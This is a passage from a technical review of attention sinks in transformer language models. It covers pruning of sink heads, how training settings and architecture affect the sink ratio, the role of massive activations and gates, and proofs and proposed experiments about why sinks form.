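Sok and colleagues then removed the highest-scoring heads together and permanently, leaving the first and last layers intact. The table shows results before and after pruning at a ratio of 12.5 percent. GSM8K requires the model to write out solutions to mathematics problems.

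| Model | MMLU | Average of eight multiple-choice tests | GSM8K | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 59.7 → 59.4 | 64.8 → 64.1 | 39.2 → 26.3 | 10.2 → 11.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3 → 63.4 | 67.3 → 66.9 | 49.1 → 44.5 | 7.7 → 11.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.1 → 69.0 | 64.9 → 64.3 | 86.1 → 31.7 | 17.3 → 19.9 |

Removing these heads barely affected the models' scores on multiple-choice tests. But Qwen3-4B lost almost two-thirds of its GSM8K score, so many of the removed heads must have been active on mathematics problems. Two established pruning methods lowered the score even further, to 18.8 and 1.7. The first-token score is therefore a better guide to which heads can be removed than those methods, but a head with a high first-token score on MMLU may still be essential for another task.

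Sok and colleagues also didn't run controls that removed heads at random or by output length, so their results don't contradict the finding that output length works better.

### Similar scores, opposite effects

*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* found no consistent relation between score and importance in Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that processes video, audio and text. The researchers removed one head at a time and tested the model on questions designed to make it report sounds or objects that aren't there. Removing head 3 in layer 15, which gave the sink 0.755 of its attention, improved the result by 1.36 percent, but removing head 12 in layer 14, which gave the sink 0.750, worsened it by 1.76 percent.

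These figures are sums over two sets of questions, so the average changes are half as large, at +0.68 and −0.88 percent. The paper gives no margins of error, and with hundreds of heads to remove, some would show changes like these by chance. The largest loss among its examples, 3.91 percent summed over both sets for a head with a score of 0.776, is harder to attribute to chance.

If removing a head improves the model's result on a test, the model can do without that head on that test, but the head is still active because its output affects the result. A dispensable head is therefore not necessarily inactive, and whether a head is dispensable depends on how one measures performance.

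The researchers in this study identified the sink by its massive activations. It was usually near the start of the prompt but wasn't the first token, so their score differs slightly from the first-token score. This difference doesn't explain the opposite effects, since they used the same sink for both heads.

### What could reconcile the results

Depth can explain only part of the disagreement. The two heads with opposite effects are in neighbouring layers in the middle of the network, where the score may be less reliable than in the deep layers that Sok and colleagues emphasise. But the head with the 3.91 percent loss is in layer 24, well into the second half of the network.

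The score does add information beyond depth. Sok and colleagues also removed whole layers, either by average first-token score or from the last layer backwards. Choosing by score preserved more multiple-choice accuracy in three of four models (58.9 against 43.9 percent in Gemma-3-4B). In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the last layers first preserved more (42.6 against 39.0 percent).

The task probably matters more. Sok and colleagues selected heads using MMLU prompts and removed the same heads for every task, so they may have removed heads that are idle on those prompts but active in calculations, like the head that is idle on Wikipedia and active on GitHub. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues avoided this problem by selecting heads separately for each input.

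Writing out an answer also gives small errors more chances to make it wrong. If pruning added a 1 percent risk of a fatal mistake at each of 100 tokens, only 37 percent of the previously correct solutions would still be correct. Qwen3-4B's score would fall from 86.1 to about 32, close to the measured 31.7. Pruning doesn't always lower scores on long answers this much. Gemma-3-4B's score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell only from 34.8 to 34.1. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions, so their 12 percent may not apply to generated text.

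Modality could matter because text is a tiny part of some inputs. One video input contained 11,140 tokens. If 50 of them were the text of the question, they would make up less than half a percent of the queries, so a head could do important work on the question and its average score would hardly drop. Scoring each type of query separately would test this explanation.

Removing heads together can also reveal losses that don't show up when heads are removed one at a time. Two heads may do the same job, so the model can lose either one but not both. Small losses can add up too. At a pruning ratio of 25 percent, Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score fell from 65.3 to 52.4. If the ratio counts heads, pruning removed 256 of them, with an average loss of 0.05 points per head. Chance variation on MMLU's 14,042 questions is about 0.4 points, so a test that removes only one head could easily miss a loss that small.

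### Zeroing a head or replacing its output by the mean

Part of the damage from zeroing a head's output may come from the method itself. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits the output into its average over a reference set of texts and the variation around that average. Zeroing removes both, whereas replacing the output with its average removes only the variation. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) warns that zeroing can make a head look important only because the head adds a constant that later layers depend on.

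This applies to sink heads, because strong attention to the BOS token can add nearly the same vector to every output. Removing many such heads at once could shift the hidden state considerably. Sok and colleagues deliberately did not correct for the lost average, so this shift could explain some of the rise in perplexity they found.

Losing the first token's contribution is a less likely explanation for the drop on GSM8K. When Fu, Zeng and colleagues zeroed only the first token's value vectors in Qwen3-8B, the GSM8K score didn't change. If Qwen3-4B behaves similarly, its score fell mainly because removing the heads also removed what they collected from other tokens, and replacing the heads' outputs with their mean wouldn't restore the score.

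*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* distinguishes two kinds of sink in image models. Some have very short value vectors, which let a head do almost nothing, while "broadcast" sinks send a substantial shared update to many tokens. Zeroing the sink's value vector hardly affected the final image representations when the vector was very short, but clearly changed them when the sink was a broadcast sink. Replacing a broadcast sink's value vector with another sink's did much less damage than replacing it with an ordinary token's.

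A broadcast sink can carry information about the image because it can attend to the whole image. The BOS token in a causal language model can't attend to later text, so it can send only a fixed vector. Even so, the distinction shows why attention alone can't predict the effect of zeroing a head.

In a pilot test with a reasoning model of 1.5 billion parameters, *Thinking Sparks!* found that mean replacement often barely distinguished between groups of heads. Zeroing can overstate a head's importance, while mean replacement does not test whether the model needs the constant part of the head's output. Using both would separate the role of the constant part from that of the part that varies with the input.

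### The score as a first filter

A high first-token score is a reasonable basis for choosing which heads to try removing, especially in deep layers of models whose main sink is the first token. The usual threshold of 0.3 is far too low for this purpose. Barbero and colleagues found that 46 percent of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B scored above 0.8, but when Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose heads by first-token score, they could remove only 8.56 percent before MMLU accuracy fell by more than 1 percent. The two studies used different inputs, but the gap is too large for the share of sink heads to be used as an estimate of how many heads are inactive.

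The model may still be able to do without a head that has a low score, because the head's sink may be at a token other than the first or its value vectors may be short at every token. The length of the head's output vector is the better second check, but the final decision requires a test on the intended task with all candidate heads removed together. That test needs to include texts that activate rare functions, such as code or calculations.

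One drawback of using output length to save computation is that the model must compute the output first. *SinkRouter* (2026) estimates whether a group of heads will attend mainly to the sink before loading the stored keys and values. If so, it skips the group and substitutes an approximation of its output that takes less computation; otherwise it runs normal attention. Because it decides during generation, the model can skip a head on prose and still use it when the text switches to code.

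## What a rise or fall in the ratio shows about training and mechanism

Changes to a model's training or design can move its sink ratio by tens of percentage points. Researchers have taken these shifts in the ratio as evidence of how well training went and of what causes sinks.

### Optimiser settings and the ratio

Sun and colleagues call the ratio a robust proxy for "optimization health". They trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one setting at a time. The baseline was trained on 100 billion tokens, although the published settings give 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens each, which would be 10 billion.

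The table shows the results for the optimiser. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, and β₂ controls how long the size of earlier gradients affects the optimiser's updates.

| Change to the baseline | Perplexity | Sink ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% |
| Learning rate × 1/4 | 11.8 | 18.6% |
| Learning rate × 1/2 | 10.7 | 31.8% |
| Learning rate × 2 | 10.0 | 51.5% |
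| Learning rate × 4 | 10.2 | 39.2% |
| No learning-rate decay | 10.7 | 56.8% |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% |
| β₂ of 0.9 instead of 0.95 | 10.1 | 49.0% |
| β₂ of 0.999 instead of 0.95 | 10.7 | 20.9% |
| Twice as many tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% |

Over these ten runs, the correlation between perplexity and the ratio is −0.77, so models that predict text better tend to have more sink heads. Much of the correlation comes from two extreme runs, the one with the lowest learning rate and the one with twice as many tokens.

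The run without learning-rate decay has clearly worse perplexity than the baseline, but its ratio is almost 11 points higher. Sun and colleagues nevertheless list it among the favourable settings. If they do so because its ratio is high, the argument is circular.

The sum of the learning rates over all training steps explains this run better. In the baseline, the learning rate falls to a tenth of its peak along a cosine curve, so it averages about 55 percent of the peak. Without decay it stays at the peak, which makes the sum about 1.8 times the baseline's, ignoring the warm-up. The ratio rises with this sum, from 18.6 percent at a quarter of the baseline's sum to 46.0 at the baseline, 56.8 at 1.8 times, and 51.5 and 63.3 in the two runs at twice the baseline's sum. It falls only in the run at four times the baseline's sum. The ratio may therefore depend more on how far training has moved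 the parameters than on how well the model predicts text.

Sun and colleagues report one value per setting and don't show how much it varies over repeated runs. In a much smaller softmax model, Rizwan and colleagues measured mean first-token masses of 0.455, 0.089 and 0.405 in three runs that differed only in their random seed. A difference like the one between 46.0 and 49.0 percent could therefore easily be due to chance.

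### Equal perplexity, very different ratios

The ratio and perplexity are no longer linked once the architecture changes. The next table lists models by Sun and colleagues that all have a perplexity of 10.1. GELU and SwiGLU are two designs for the feed-forward block.

| Model | Sink ratio |
|---|---|
| GELU instead of SwiGLU | 69.3% |
| 16 heads of dimension 256 per layer | 52.1% |
| Baseline, with SwiGLU and 32 heads of dimension 128 | 46.0% |
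| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% |
| A gate on each head | 6.4% |

A model with a single linear layer in place of each feed-forward block had the worst perplexity in these experiments, 12.5, but its ratio was still 58.9 percent. A model with only attention layers had the highest ratio, 73.9 percent, and a perplexity of 10.8.

Head dimension has a particularly strong effect on the ratio. With 32 heads per layer, raising the dimension from 8 to 128 increased the ratio from 4.1 to 46.0 percent and lowered perplexity from 11.3 to 10.1. Sun and colleagues think that a head needs enough dimensions to separate the sink's key well from all other keys. Wider heads can thus both improve a model and strengthen its sinks, without either change causing the other.

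Gu and colleagues found a clear counterexample by varying only the weight decay in their small models:

| Weight decay | Sink-head share | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.20% | 3.72 |
| 0.001 | 15.39% | 3.72 |
| 0.01 | 15.23% | 3.72 |
| 0.1 | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| 0.5 | 41.08% | 3.80 |
| 1.0 | 37.71% | 3.90 |
| 2.0 | 6.13% | 4.23 |
| 5.0 | 0.01% | 5.24 |

Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.5 more than doubles the attention-sink ratio. It also increases the loss by 0.07, which raises perplexity by about 7 percent. The sink disappears only when weight decay is strong enough to seriously damage the model.

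In both studies, a weight decay of 0.1 produced more sinks than none. It improved perplexity in the 7-billion-parameter model but not in the small one, so it seems to encourage sinks directly rather than through better perplexity. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues, 2026) suggests a reason. It compares a head in which every token attends to the first token with one in which every token attends to itself. For a simplified input of n tokens at right angles to one another, the parameters needed for the first pattern incur a weight-decay penalty of κ√n, and those for the second incur κn, where κ sets how far the highest attention score exceeds the others. With 64 tokens, these penalties are 8κ and 64κ. Weight decay therefore favours the sink, although the 15.20 percent measured without it shows that sinks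 also form in its absence.

Another counterexample comes from small models that Gu and colleagues trained with six methods of encoding position. The model with a learned relative position signal had the highest share, 35.53 percent, and by far the worst loss, 5.45. The model with the best loss, 3.71, had a share of 20.78 percent.

A very low ratio in an ordinary softmax model can be a sign that training was too short or went wrong. In experiments by Gu and colleagues, sinks appeared after 1,000 to 2,000 of 20,000 training steps, later when the learning rate was small, and did not form when the model saw too little distinct text. A high ratio shows only that the model has trained past the stage at which sinks form.

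### Model size and the first token of the test

Evidence on whether larger models have more sink heads is mixed. Gu and colleagues compared five families and found that larger models tended to have more sink heads only in Pythia. In Llama-2, the share of sink heads was 92.47 percent at 7B and 91.69 percent at 13B. In their own softmax models, however, the share rose from 18.18 percent at about 60 million parameters to 45.11 percent at 1 billion. Barbero and colleagues found that larger models in the Llama 3.1 family had more heads above a stricter threshold of 0.8, which leaves more room for the share to grow than a threshold of 0.3 does.

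Larger models in a family usually differ from smaller ones in more than size. They may also have wider heads or have been trained on more text, and the results of Sun and colleagues suggest that either could raise the ratio.

Later training can greatly change a model's usefulness while barely changing its ratio. Gu and colleagues compared four base models with their chat versions, and in three of them the ratio changed by less than one percentage point. In the fourth, Mistral-7B, it fell from 97.49 percent in the base model to 88.34 percent in the chat version.

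The test input can matter more than any of these differences. Kiya and colleagues measured the ratio for a version of Mistral-7B with and without a BOS token at the start of the text. It was 98.33 percent with the token and 3.43 percent without it. For Llama-2-7B, the ratio only fell from 93.21 to 93.05 percent when the token was removed. Someone who left out the BOS token and treated the ratio as a measure of quality would conclude that Mistral-7B had been trained badly.

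### Removing massive activations from trained models

Sinks and massive activations usually occur on the same tokens, so they may be a single mechanism. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argue that massive activations drive the sink. The two appear at about the same depth, and both emerged after about 1,000 training steps in Pythia models.

An experiment in Llama 3 8B tested the causal claim by removing what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the BOS token's hidden state. That state then stayed at most twice as long as the other tokens' states, instead of growing to at least a hundred times their length. The sink-head share fell to zero throughout the network.

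Other models required intervention in more layers. In Qwen2-7B the activations build up in two layers, so Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues had to intervene in both. In Pythia 410M they intervened in four. They also report cases where sinks survived the intervention.

The intervention removes everything the feed-forward block adds to the token, including entries of ordinary size. In a narrower test on Pythia 410M, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues only limited how large any entry of the BOS token's state could become. Sinks tended to weaken as the limit fell, but irregularly. The Llama 3 8B result is therefore strong evidence that the model's sink depends on the first feed-forward block, and somewhat weaker evidence that the extreme entries are the reason.

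Sun and colleagues explain how such entries can produce a sink. Before a hidden state h enters an attention block, most current models rescale it to a standard length:

normalised h = √d · h / ‖h‖

In a state with 4,096 entries, √d is 64. If every entry is 0.2, rescaling turns each into 1. If one entry is 2,000 and the rest are 0.2, the large entry becomes 64 and the others shrink to 0.0064. The rescaled vector is then almost the same whatever the small entries were, so the token's key is nearly constant across texts and a head can learn queries that match it reliably.

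The same arithmetic explains why larger activations don't produce more sinks. At 2,000, the large entry already makes up more than 99.99 percent of the vector's squared length, so increasing it further changes almost nothing. When Sun and colleagues trained without weight decay, the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275, while the sink ratio fell from 46.0 to 33.8 percent.

### Training models without massive activations

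Sun and colleagues then trained models in which large entries couldn't build up in the usual way. "Sandwich" models also rescale each block's output before adding it to the hidden state. DynamicTanh replaces rescaling with a function that squashes each entry separately. The last two rows of the table come from their other experiments.

| Model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
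| Baseline | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, with input rescaled only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Gate on each channel of the head outputs | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |

Strong and weak sinks each occur with both large and small activations, and perplexity is nearly the same in all four cases. Neither the sink ratio nor activation size can therefore be inferred from the other.

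The sandwich models are less conclusive than they look because the table gives absolute sizes rather than relative ones. In the example above, an entry of 92 among entries of 0.2 would still make up 98 percent of the squared length and turn the token into a nearly constant vector, so these models could be using a milder version of the same mechanism. DynamicTanh rules this out because it treats each entry separately, so a large entry can't shrink the others. Its ratio of 61.0 percent is good evidence that a model can form sinks through a different mechanism.

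This also reconciles the two studies. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues broke a mechanism that a trained model had come to depend on, whereas the DynamicTanh model never had that mechanism and learned a different one during training. Massive activations can therefore be necessary for the sink in Llama 3 8B without being necessary for sinks in general. Gu and colleagues' result supports this, since their learned keys took over as the sink without causing massive activations.

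One could test this explanation by continuing to train Llama 3 8B with the intervention in place. If the sink returned while the activations stayed small, the model would have learned to produce it through another mechanism.

The experiment by Kiya and colleagues suggests why attention sinks and massive activations so often occur together. When they forced a token to attend only to itself, it developed both, and forcing it only in the early layers was enough for most of the effect. Attending only to itself early on can therefore cause a token to develop both, so their appearing together doesn't establish that one causes the other.

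### What gates do to the sink

A gate on a head is a factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's output. The model computes it from the current token's hidden state:

gᵢ = σ(w · xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the hidden state, w is a learned vector and σ is the sigmoid function. The head can then contribute almost nothing to a token by setting g close to 0, so it doesn't need to attend to a token with a small value vector.

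Qiu and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test, summarised by Rizwan and colleagues, in a model with 15 billion parameters. Giving each head its own gate reduced the first token's mean share of attention from 46.7 to 4.8 percent and the largest activation from about 1,053 to 94. When all heads shared one gate, the activations still fell, but the first token still received 30.1 percent of the attention.

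Sun and colleagues found the same pattern. Their sink ratio fell from 46.0 percent to 6.4 percent with a gate per head, but only to 31.2 percent with a single gate per token. The two studies' figures are close by coincidence, since one study measured average attention and the other counted heads.

The gate has to depend on the current context. When Sun and colleagues used constant gates, the ratio stayed between 41.3 and 44.3 percent. It was 41.1 percent with gates that depended only on position and 31.1 percent with gates that depended only on the token's embedding.

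Rizwan and colleagues couldn't reproduce the effect on sinks in their pilot with models of about 1 million parameters. The gate halved the largest activation, from 74.9 to 36.2, while the sink mass fell from 0.316 to 0.261. With three seeds per model and standard deviations of 0.198 and 0.175, the difference in sink mass is about a third of its standard error. Detecting a true difference of that size would take roughly 90 seeds per model.

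The pilot therefore doesn't contradict the larger experiments. Its gates were also mostly open, averaging 0.686 after 1,500 training steps, compared with 0.116 in Qiu and colleagues' model, so they did little to help a head reduce its output.

Gated heads still use softmax, so each query's attention weights sum to 1. This constraint alone therefore can't explain the sink. It matters when the head has no other way to keep unwanted attention out of its output.

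### Explanations that all allow a high ratio

Researchers disagree about what sinks do for a model. One view is that the sink's value vector actively suppresses information. There are at least five other accounts, and a high ratio is compatible with all of them.

Barbero and colleagues think that sinks limit over-mixing. Attention averages information from many tokens, so repeated averaging could make all hidden states alike. Súkeník and colleagues examined this by blending two attention patterns:

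(1 − λ) · attention to itself + λ · even attention to all available tokens

A proof shows that more even attention doesn't always make tokens more alike, because a head's value and output matrices can counteract the averaging. This counteracting effect was rare in the trained models tested. About half the heads met a condition under which similarity must rise as attention becomes more even, and few met the condition for a fall. In Llama 3 8B, replacing the learned attention with even attention made the tokens considerably more similar.

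This supports the idea that models need to limit mixing, but not that they need a sink to do it, because a token that attends only to itself doesn't mix with others either. Súkeník and colleagues found that 9.5 percent of the heads in Gemma 7B, 6 percent in GPT-2 medium and 0.6 percent in Llama 3.1 8B put at least 40 percent of their attention on the current token. Their comparison of the two patterns could explain why sinks are more common, but weight decay would then be part of the explanation.

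Gu and colleagues describe the first token's key as a bias that stores spare attention. If they are right, the sink should move to any suitable extra key and disappear when attention weights no longer have to sum to 1, and both happened in their experiments. Their account describes how a head gets rid of spare attention but doesn't explain why so many heads have it.

### Short contexts and missing training losses

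Sun and colleagues connect sinks with short-range context. They observed that sink heads give most of their remaining attention to nearby tokens, and suggest that the first token helps such heads ignore distant ones. To test this, they changed which positions counted towards the training loss:

| Positions in the loss | Perplexity | Sink ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% |
| 1 to 1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3% |
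| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0% |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% |

The maximum length hardly affects the ratio, but leaving out the early positions nearly eliminates it. Sun and colleagues conclude that models develop most sinks for predictions from short contexts.

The low ratios in the last four models may have another explanation. Every ratio was measured on 64-token inputs, and in these models, predictions at those positions never counted toward the training loss. The models may simply not have learned to use a sink at those positions, and may still use one heavily after position 1,024. Measuring attention from the later positions would settle this.

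Rizwan and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained the same softmax model with two different losses, one covering every position and one covering only the answer to a question at the end. The mean first-token mass was 0.316 with the first loss and 0.049 with the second. Both models answered about a third of the questions correctly, not far above the 25 percent they would get by returning any value in the text. Rizwan and colleagues conclude that the training objective produces the sink, not the architecture. But gates and sigmoid attention can also remove the sink, so the objective and the architecture must both contribute.

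In both experiments, attention to the first token fell at query positions where no prediction was required. This suggests that a head uses a sink when a prediction is required and the head has nothing useful to add to it. This interpretation is tentative, because even a position without its own loss affects later predictions through its keys and values.

Gu and colleagues' results with different position methods are also evidence against the short-range account. One method, ALiBi, subtracts from each attention score a penalty proportional to distance, which directly favours nearby tokens. If sinks mainly served that purpose, ALiBi should have made many of them unnecessary. But the sink-head share was 20.78 percent with ALiBi, compared with 18.18 percent with rotation and 20.35 percent with no position signal. However, ALiBi applies the same penalty to every query in a head, so it can't replace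 a sink that a head uses only for some queries.

### Sinks as gates

Fu, Zeng and colleagues argue that the sink itself works as a gate, because the factor 1 − Aᵢ₁, which scales the content's part of the head's output, has the form of a sigmoid:

1 − Aᵢ₁ = σ(Lᵢ − sᵢ₁)

Here sᵢ₁ is the first token's score, and Lᵢ is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all other scores. In the invented head for "The river froze overnight", the last query's scores are 3, 0, 1 and 0. This gives L = ln(1 + 2.72 + 1) = 1.55 and σ(1.55 − 3) = 0.19, which is the attention left for the other three tokens when "The" gets 0.81.

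The formula for the factor holds for any softmax row, so it can't show by itself that models use the first token as a gate. The experiments in which real gates replaced the sink are better evidence.

Fu, Zeng and colleagues also use the average of this factor to measure how much each head contributes. For ordinary models, it is 1 minus the first-token score. They added a training penalty that evens out this measure across the heads in a layer, and report better performance. A layer would satisfy the penalty if all its heads had the same score, whether 0.9 or 0.1. The improvement is therefore evidence that balance between heads helps, but not necessarily that weaker sinks do.

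### Tasks that force a sink

In the trigger task from *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (March 2026), the model must respond to the trigger with the average of all tokens since the BOS token, including the trigger. At every other position it must output zero.

The proof that a single-layer softmax model needs a sink for this task is by contradiction. If a query without a trigger gave a noticeable share of its attention to ordinary tokens, their value vectors would have to be close to zero, because the query's output must be zero. But the model must use those same value vectors to calculate the average when the tokens appear before a trigger. If the vectors were close to zero, two inputs with different averages would produce nearly the same output, and at least one output would be wrong. The query therefore has to send almost all its attention to the BOS token,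 whose value vector isn't needed to calculate the average.

The proof also covers other attention functions if the weights in each row must sum to at least some minimum and adding a token never increases another token's weight. ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't constrain the sum of the weights, can solve the task with no attention to the BOS token.

Súkeník and colleagues generalised the result in May 2026. They assume that the BOS token contributes nothing to the output and that the head must copy ordinary tokens in some situations. They also assume conditions that prevent value vectors from cancelling, such as all the embeddings in a sequence lying on one side of a plane through the origin. Under these assumptions, a head can output zero for a token only if that token attends entirely to the BOS token. They found that the geometric conditions usually hold in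 trained language models.

These theorems show what a head must do if it has such a task, but not how many heads in a language model have one. For models with several layers, the March proof guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at one position without a trigger. A large model could meet that requirement with a sink ratio close to zero, so neither a high nor a low ratio tests the theorem.

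### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The key-bias, gating and trigger accounts agree that heads sometimes need to add almost nothing. They differ mainly in whether they describe how heads do this, the effect of doing it, or a task that requires it. Their more important disagreement is with the accounts based on over-mixing and short-range context.

Researchers could separate these by training otherwise identical models, each with one addition that meets only some of the proposed needs. The first addition is the gate described above. The second adds a learned bonus, computed from the current token, to that token's attention score for itself. This makes it easy to avoid mixing in information from other tokens, but the head still outputs the token's own value vector. The third adds a similar bonus to the scores for nearby tokens.

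| Addition | If heads need to avoid mixing | If heads need to output nothing | If heads need to favour nearby tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate on the head output | Sink shrinks | Sink shrinks | Sink stays |
| Bonus for the token itself | Sink shrinks | Sink stays | Sink stays |
| Bonus for nearby tokens | Sink stays | Sink stays | Sink shrinks |

Two studies of large models have already answered the question in the first row, finding that gates removed most of the sink. A gate scales near and distant tokens alike, so this result counts against short-range context as the only reason for sinks. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by combining the two ideas, treating the sink as a gate for heads that specialise in nearby text.

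The bonus for the token itself would decide between the other two columns. If the sink moved to the diagonal of the attention matrix and perplexity stayed the same, preventing mixing would be enough to explain the sink. If the sink stayed on the first token, that would mean heads need a way to add nothing at all. The measurement would have to cover the queries that count towards the training loss and include sinks at every position. It would also need several seeds per model, because changing only the seed changed the sink mass fivefold in the small models of Rizwan and colleagues.
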